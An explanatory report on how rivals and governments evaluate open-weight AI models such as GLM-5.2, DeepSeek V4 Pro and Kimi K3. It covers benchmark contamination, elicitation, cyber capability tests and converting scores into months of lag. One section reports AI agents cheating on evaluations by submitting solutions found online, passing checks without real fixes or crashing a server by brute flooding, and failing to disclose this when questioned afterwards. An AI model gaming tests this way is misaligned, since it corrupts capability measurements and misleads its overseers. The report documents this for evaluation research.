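# What open-weight model releases reveal about a developer's or a state's best AI

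## What open weights are and what question they are asked to answer

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. American examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo. Chinese examples include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. Many of the best-known models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models, are closed, which means their developers keep the weights and customers can use the models only through a service.

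Each release also gives rivals and governments a sample of what a competitor can build. They can test the model in private and draw conclusions about the developer, and from the developer about its country. These conclusions are hard to draw reliably because the developer may have a better model that it has not released, and another laboratory in the same country may have an even better one.

### What is in the file

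Today's language models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Training sets the weights. When the model makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a very long list of numbers. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

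Training has two main stages. Pre-training, the first and larger stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about language, code and the world, but it is more likely to continue a text than to carry out an instruction. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards successful attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. Developers can post-train the same base model in different ways, producing several finished models with quite different scores.

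Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Someone who downloads weights gets the model and has to supply the rest of the system.

### What a downloader can do

Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own machines, so a government can ask it sensitive questions without the developer seeing them. The hardware needed varies widely. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b, fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI describes as a "3T-class" model, has around three trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, the parameters would take up about 1.5 terabytes, or the memory of about nineteen such chips, and running the model would require more.

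Anyone who downloads the weights can also inspect the model, reading off its design and watching its internal values change as it processes a question, whereas a closed service returns text and perhaps a few figures. They can also retrain the model and change anything, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model, but on the developer's computers and terms.

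Lastly, the downloader can keep the model. A hosting site can take a file down, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made. Access to a closed model is less secure. Lambert (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that a US export restriction in June 2026 amounted to a ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 soon afterwards. A tester halfway through a study of Fable 5 could have lost access to it, while one with the GLM-5.2 weights can repeat the same experiment years later.

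### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

People often call these releases open source, but most include less than the term implies. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defines open source AI as including the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that standard and found that none included the data recipe. Fully open models exist, mostly from research groups. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along the spectrum of openness because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their data.

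The missing training data limits what anyone can prove from a release. A tester who has only the weights can find out what the model does, but cannot look up whether the test questions were in the training data or how much of that data a rival's model generated.

Licences also differ. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from model-hosting services above a $20 million threshold. These differences matter little for intelligence purposes because licence restrictions are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Enforcement would be even harder against a foreign government testing a model in private.

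### Four quantities

Someone who asks how good a developer's AI is may mean any of four things:

- M is the score a tester measures on the released weights.
- E is the most that anyone can bring those weights to do, using better prompts, tools or further training.
- D is the developer's internal frontier, the capability of the best model it has, released or not.
- S is the capability of the best system in the developer's country, whether a company, a university or the state holds it.

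Outsiders observe only M. They can get closer to E by trying harder, but failing to get any closer doesn't prove that they have reached it. They have to infer D and S.

Put all four on one scale, at the date of release. The developer has the model it published, so D cannot be lower than what that model can do. The developer is part of its country, so S cannot be lower than D. If the test is clean, meaning that the score reflects real ability, then

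M ≤ D ≤ S.

This is the only firm inference that a release supports, and it holds even with fairly poor testing. A tester who writes poor prompts or withholds useful tools will get an M that is too low, which weakens the lower bound but leaves the inequality true.

Errors that inflate a model's score make it unreliable as a floor on the developer's best system. The most familiar is contamination, in which the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. In an invented test of 100 questions, a model has seen 30 in training and answers all of them from memory. It solves half of the other 70, so it scores 65, although it would score about 50 on fresh questions. A rival who treats 65 as a floor will conclude that the developer has a system at that level or better, but the evidence supports a floor of only 50. The rival does not know about the 30 questions and so cannot correct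 for them.

Amazon's launch figures for Ergo show why this is a practical worry. Amazon (2026) tested its own model and its competitors' models on public benchmarks and on held-out tasks from its own businesses, whose data it kept out of training. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Amazon's held-out software engineering tasks, Kimi scored 58.6, well behind Opus 5.5 (85.3) and Astra (80.8). Contamination could explain this pattern, but so could honest training that concentrated on the kinds of problem in public benchmarks, or a difference between the two sets of tasks. Amazon also had an interest in a test on which Ergo beat every other open-weight model. The results don't prove contamination, but they do show that a floor based on one public benchmark can be well above a floor based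 on unfamiliar work.

Even a correct floor may be far below the developer's best model. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to its closed model o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and that its training used techniques informed by OpenAI's most advanced internal systems, including o3. A rival who had only the gpt-oss file could have set a correct floor for OpenAI but not learned how far above it OpenAI's best model was. Developers can also lower a release's abilities on purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights, so a weak hacking score from that file would reflect this decision as well as Moonshot's ability.

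Using open-weight models to rank two countries is riskier than using them to set a lower bound on one country's best AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives scores for 3 December 2026 on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. An analyst who looked only at open-weight models would have ranked China first, even though Claude Fable 5.2, a closed American model, scored 368.

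E needs separate treatment because it can be higher than D. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made K3.1 Pro by putting substantially more computing power into the post-training of Kimi K3, an earlier release. The score on its internal benchmark for long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Moonshot did that work itself, so the gain counts towards D. If a richer American laboratory had downloaded K3 in August and made the same improvement first, the higher score would have counted towards E, since the weights were Moonshot's. But the computers, the training tasks and much of the skill would have been American, and Moonshot might have had nothing as good at the time. A score reached by retraining is therefore a lower bound for E only, and an analyst who reports it as the developer's own level has partly measured the resources and skill of the analyst's own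 side.

E is often the number that matters for safety, because a malicious user would also retrain the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a developer should test a reasonable range of modifications before release. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field, even with OpenAI's own leading training methods.

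### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

Open-weight releases predate the current contest. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, and BigScience, an international volunteer project, released BLOOM in 2022. The table lists the releases that matter most for judging developers and states.

| Weights public | Model | Developer | What stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta (US) | Small models that rivalled far larger closed ones |
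| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta (US) | Largest version has 405 billion parameters |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | Scores comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu (China) | 11 index points above GLM-5.1 at the same size |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Starting point for K3.1 Pro |
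| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu (China) | Custom licence in place of GLM-5.2's MIT terms |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Top open-weight score in early December 2026 |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon (US) | Top American open-weight score at the same date |

Meta offered the first LLaMA models to the research community. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version, trained only on publicly available data, outperformed GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size. For the next two years, the best-known open-weight models were largely Western, from Meta and the French company Mistral, although DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing theirs.

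DeepSeek-R1 changed outsiders' view of China's best AI. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering, and it appeared when OpenAI's o1 was the best-known model of that kind. Outsiders had much less evidence about China's S than about that of the United States, and R1 raised their lower bound for it a long way in one step. R1's closeness to the frontier does not by itself explain the reaction. By Raschka's reckoning, it arrived 130 days after a closed model had first reached its score, whereas Llama 3.1 405B had a lag of only 71 days in 2024. Llama 3.1 did not raise anyone's estimate of S for the United States, because closed American models already scored higher.

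The release also came with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explains how DeepSeek trained the model. A first attempt, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. DeepSeek then took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning followed, then more fine-tuning on selected outputs and other data, then a second round of reinforcement learning. Outsiders could run the finished model themselves instead of trusting the company's scores. They could also see that the improvement came from post-training, on a base model DeepSeek had released only the month before. Anyone who tested DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and took its score as the limit of China's AI capability was wrong by the end of January.

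Some of the reaction to R1 went too far. R1 had come close to a model that OpenAI had chosen to sell, which reveals little about what OpenAI had in development. Within months, as Özcan and colleagues note, OpenAI and Anthropic released closed models that clearly outperformed their predecessors, and DeepSeek then made up most of the gap with an update to R1. But R1 had a lasting effect on competitors. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* attributes OpenAI's return to open weights in August 2025 to open competitors, beginning with R1. Seventeen months after R1's release, Shen (2026) used DeepSeek's name to describe the arrival of GLM-5.2 in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*.

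By the autumn of 2026 such moments had become fairly routine. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both at 53. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) called it the first open-weight, or soon to be open-weight, model to score so highly against the frontier. Moonshot released the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on the hosting site Hugging Face. Until the release, outsiders could send the model prompts but could not examine its internals.

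## How a rival tests a downloaded model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests foreign open-weight models and publishes the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 round of tests that compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

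CAISI documented its procedure in more detail when it tested GLM-5.2. Zhipu (Z.ai) released the weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July.

### Setting up the model

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. Because they didn't use Z.ai's service or another company's hosted version, Z.ai never saw the questions, and no host could filter the answers or substitute a different version of the model.

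CAISI then had to choose a numerical precision. GLM-5.2 comes in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version, which stores each of the model's 744 billion parameters less precisely. The 8-bit version needs about 0.75 terabytes of memory instead of about 1.5, but the rounding can make the model somewhat less capable. CAISI chose 8 bits because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. An agency that wanted to measure the model's full ability, and had enough chips, might prefer the 16-bit version.

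Other settings also affect the score, including how much text the model can take in, how long its answers can run, how randomly it chooses words, and what standing instructions it receives. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended values and set the model's reasoning to the maximum.

Before relying on any new result, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics contest), and got the same results. This makes it much less likely that CAISI configured the model badly and made it look weaker than it is. Repeating the tests can't detect contamination, because a model that memorised the questions in training will do equally well for both testers.

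Both of those tests also consist of short questions, so they are a poor check on the set-up for long tasks. In a long task, the model works as an agent, repeatedly writing down a step, running a command and reading the output. The software that runs this loop affects the score. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for its V4 Pro model, according to ForkLog. CAISI (2026) measured 74% for the same model. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and budget. A gap of six or seven points between a developer and a rival is therefore not good evidence that either has been dishonest.

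The budget limits how much text an agent can process. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and CAISI combines three counts:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million unique tokens and, with rereading, takes in ten million. Its weighted total is 400,000 for output, 230,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input, or 830,000. This is under the 1 million limit CAISI set for two of its agent tests but over the 500,000 limit it set for SWE-bench Verified. Using the same limit and agent software for every model makes the comparison more even, but a model may fail a task it would have finished with more time or with software its developer had tuned for it.

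### The scores

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and included most of its scores in the GLM-5.2 report. The table gives percentages. The American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, are closed.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
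| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 48.4 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Yes | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 38.1 |
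| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | – | 46 | 79 | – |

In mathematics the four models are almost level. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 amounts to about half a problem. The models differ much more on PortBench, which CAISI built and whose questions it keeps private. Each model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points, about seven times the combined standard error, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

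Contamination might explain the contrast. The three mathematics sets date from 2024 and 2025, so their questions and answers could easily have entered the training data of a 2026 model. Nobody outside CAISI could have obtained PortBench's questions for training by any ordinary route.

This explanation is less convincing in light of the scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that CAISI also tested in the V4 Pro evaluation. It scored between 90% and 93% on the three mathematics sets and 41% on PortBench, much like V4 Pro. The two software tests allow a closer comparison because they cover the same field. V4 Pro fell from 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified to 44% on the held-out PortBench, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% to 41%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell from 79% to 60%, and GPT-5.5 only from 81% to 78%. OpenAI's small model may have been as contaminated as DeepSeek's large one, but a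 simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and weaker models lose more on it. The hacking results fit this view, since the Chinese models trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that test is public.

An easy test can hide large differences between models. In its late-2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI listed scores for several older models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they scored 25.4% and 63.0%. DeepSeek's later V3.1 scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but its MMLU-Pro score was only 1.5 points higher than R1's. An analyst who relied on MMLU-Pro would have missed both the gap between R1 and GPT-5 and DeepSeek's progress in closing it.

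### What the developers claimed

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if coding includes hacking, but disputed the comparison with Claude. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. Some of Z.ai's own results also cast doubt on the comparison. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2 scored only half as high as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming jobs.

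DeepSeek's case is less clear-cut than CAISI's account suggests. CAISI read DeepSeek's data as placing V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI's own tests placed it near GPT-5, an older model. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, says the model falls marginally short of GPT-5.4 on reasoning and is about three to six months behind the leading models, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight months. On DeepSeek's internal test of agent work, V4 Pro scored 67%, against 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5. This result was also more modest than those on the public benchmarks in the report, even though DeepSeek had an incentive to present its model well.

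CAISI and DeepSeek therefore disagreed more about which scores to count than about individual scores. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well and still report the scores accurately.

### Can anyone check the examiner?

A government that tests a rival's model may want a particular result. When CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation came out in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". After the V4 Pro evaluation, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. CAISI's chart showed China falling further behind, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap.

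PortBench is especially open to this criticism. Much of CAISI's case against the developers' claims rests on it, yet outsiders can't run it to check whether its tasks suit American models or whether its automatic marking works. Publishing the questions would resolve those doubts, but developers could then train their next models on them.

CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did unexpectedly well. But the original choice could still have been slanted. CAISI had known since September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and hacking, although a security agency would want to test those skills anyway. The set of benchmarks has also changed. The GLM-5.2 results include ExploitBench, which the V4 Pro evaluation lacked, and omit ARC-AGI-2.

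Because the weights are open, anyone with enough chips can download GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro, copy CAISI's settings and repeat the public tests to check its results. Other examiners can run their own private tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, has a set of short hacking tasks separate from CAISI's. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performs about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6, which CAISI also chose as the nearest match in hacking. The two institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but a badly designed CAISI test would be unlikely to produce the same match by accident.

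Outside evidence on general ability is more favorable to GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 56 for Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5 and 44 for V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 clearly leads V4 Pro on that index, but the two are too close to separate on PortBench. PortBench measures one kind of programming, so a low score on it should not be treated as a measure of the model's overall ability.

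Held-out tests also need protection from the companies whose models are being tested. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so its private questions left its machines only when it tested American models. This would matter if an American company kept the questions and trained on them. There is no evidence that one did, but PortBench is better protected from Chinese developers than from American ones.

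### Testing before the weights are out

In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3 before they could download its weights. Moonshot AI had put the model on its service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. It covers only hacking, and the institutes say they ran a selective set of tests because of how the model was hosted.

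One of these was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. On average, these models gained full control, meaning they could run any code they liked, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

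These scores do not quite match those in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, completed two weeks earlier. In that assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. The unnamed American models in the K3 test may have been newer, but GLM-5.2's weights had not changed, so the difference of two or three points in its score probably comes from how the institutes ran the test. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that difference, and the American lead over K3 is far larger.

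The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to break into and move through in 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. The network has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so these results do not directly apply to a well-guarded company.

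K3 also completed the entire attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models in earlier tests managed six and seven out of ten. That single success shows that K3 could do it but gives only a rough idea of how often, since one in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparison because every attempt contributes to it.

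The institutes also calculated an overall hacking score for K3, but with a wider margin of error than for the other models. They had to base it on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. A better result on one unusual set of browser flaws could have changed K3's score a lot.

Testing a model through the developer's service has two further problems. The developer can record the questions, so a government has to decide whether to use up its best private tests. The model behind the service may also differ from the file the developer later publishes, and testers can't compare the two until the file is out.

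Moonshot then released K3's weights and a technical report, as TechInformed noted. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own machines, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* broadly agrees with the July result. K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested that solved a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. On FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended research on real software, K3 made some progress but solved nothing. The strongest closed models kept a clear advantage on the hardest tests. The quick preliminary test had correctly ranked K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best American models, although it could not place it precisely. The ranking among open-weight models soon changed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on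 a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI.

### Errors that make a model look weaker

A small mistake in the instructions can lower a model's score. For the mathematics tests, Z.ai supplies a short prompt instructing GLM-5.2 to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence rating. CAISI used this prompt and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A tester who overlooked it would have scored GLM-5.2 at around 86% to 94% in mathematics and reported an American lead that was mostly due to the missing prompt.

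That prompt was easy to find because Z.ai had published it. Other improvements take work, such as trying many prompts, building better tools, or letting the model make several attempts and pick the best. UK AISI says it did no special elicitation of this kind for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and that its results probably slightly understate the models' maximum ability. It did test whether its token budget was too small. It had allowed five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, though the smaller budget may have lowered individual scores.

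Refusals can also lower hacking and biology scores, because a model that declines a task scores nothing on it even if it has the skill. UK AISI found that V4 Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly ones that involved reverse-engineering compiled software, and got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so its low ExploitBench score reflects ability. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals. It also did not retrain the model to raise its scores, which can make a larger difference.

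### Errors that make a model look stronger

Contamination is harder to deal with. Without the training data, testers mostly rely on questions that the model cannot have seen. They can write new ones and keep them private, as CAISI did with PortBench, or use contests held after the developer finished training. Both kinds of question eventually stop being useful, because contest questions soon spread online and private ones leak as more people use them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles "semi-private" because a few outside parties may already have seen them.

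Agents can also find the answers during the test, even when the training data was clean. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that their colleagues at CAISI searched the logs of past tests for cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles taken from old competitions, they found three cases in which GPT-5 submitted a published solution it had found online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the automatic checks without properly fixing the fault. In another test, GPT-4o had to crash a server through a particular flaw. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the marking software accepted that as a success.

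Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. The cases CAISI names all involve American models, so missing them would have slightly exaggerated the American lead. CAISI cautions that its search tool may miss some cases and that the logs cover different models on different tests, so the counts do not show that DeepSeek's models cheat less.

Newer models still cheat on evaluations. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it on hacking tasks. The Decoder reports that the rate ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. When the models were questioned afterwards, their answers did not reliably disclose the cheating. UK AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability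 score.

A downloaded model is easier to police in this way because the tester controls the machine and can record everything the model writes, including its reasoning. UK AISI could not do this for every closed model. It had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

### The American models on the other side of the comparison

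Testing an open-weight model shows how far it is from the frontier only if someone has tested the frontier models as well. CAISI had unusually good access to those models. Closed models normally run behind separate filters that block dangerous requests, but CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with those filters switched off, although any refusals trained into the models themselves remained. UK AISI and CAISI did the same with the American models they compared with Kimi K3.

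A Chinese agency could not expect the same help from OpenAI or Anthropic. If it paid for Opus 4.8 like any other customer and asked the model to build browser attacks, the filters could stop the work partway through. The agency would then record a lower score than CAISI did and might conclude that China was closer to the American frontier than it was. It could not test Mythos Preview without special access, because Anthropic never released it broadly.

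The agency could download an American open-weight model and test it without outside filters, just as CAISI tested GLM-5.2, but its results would understate what the best American models can do. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 42.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and 63.0% for the closed GPT-5.

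## How test scores become a lag in months

In CAISI's tables, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score below the best American models, but a gap in percentage points doesn't show how many months behind they are. Analysts therefore combine each model's scores into one figure and calculate the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a public closed model first reached the same figure. Estimates for models released since the start of 2025 range from about two months to about ten, and much of that spread comes from differences in how analysts convert the scores.

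### One ability figure for each model

A plain average of test scores counts a question that every model solves as heavily as one that almost none can solve. It also can't compare models that took different tests. CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

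p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if θ is 1 higher than δ, and to 95% if it is 3 higher.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI starts from a grid of results, with models down one side and tasks along the other, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit it. A task that only strong models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. The fit for the V4 Pro evaluation in May 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its CTF-Archive hacking test and used the fitted statistical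 model to estimate the score on the whole set.

The gap between two AI models is easiest to understand as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this statistical model, the odds equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing one AI model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

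CAISI publishes θ on a stretched scale like the one used for chess ratings. In its CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds. (The May evaluation describes 200 points as a threefold change, which is nearly the same, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.) GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

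On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99% of the time. Few tests have enough questions to detect so small a difference, so models far apart in ability can get similar scores on easy mathematics.

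A fourteenfold difference in odds also looks smaller when a benchmark averages easy and hard tasks together. On a hypothetical test where V4 Pro has a 95% chance of solving half the tasks and a 10% chance of solving the rest, it would average about 53%. GPT-5.5, with fourteen times the odds on each task, would average about 80%. The real results on ARC-AGI-2 (46% and 79%) and PortBench (44% and 78%) are fairly close to these.

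Each of the two ability scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, which corresponds to a ratio of odds between about 11 and 18. The margin of error accounts for the limited number of results but not for the choice of tests, which can have a much larger effect.

The model also assumes that a single number can describe ability, which is only roughly true. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any task should be about three times V4 Pro's. Yet V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests. Opus 4.6's lead came mainly from hacking, software and abstract puzzles. An agency that gave more weight to mathematics would have scored the two closer together and reported a shorter lag for V4 Pro from the same test results.

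### From an ability figure to a date

Once every model has an ability score, an analyst can measure an open model's lag by counting the months since a closed model first scored as high. CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro runs from August 2025, when OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5, to late April 2026, when DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights. GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4 Pro, and CAISI rated its overall ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The lag between those two release dates is about six months.

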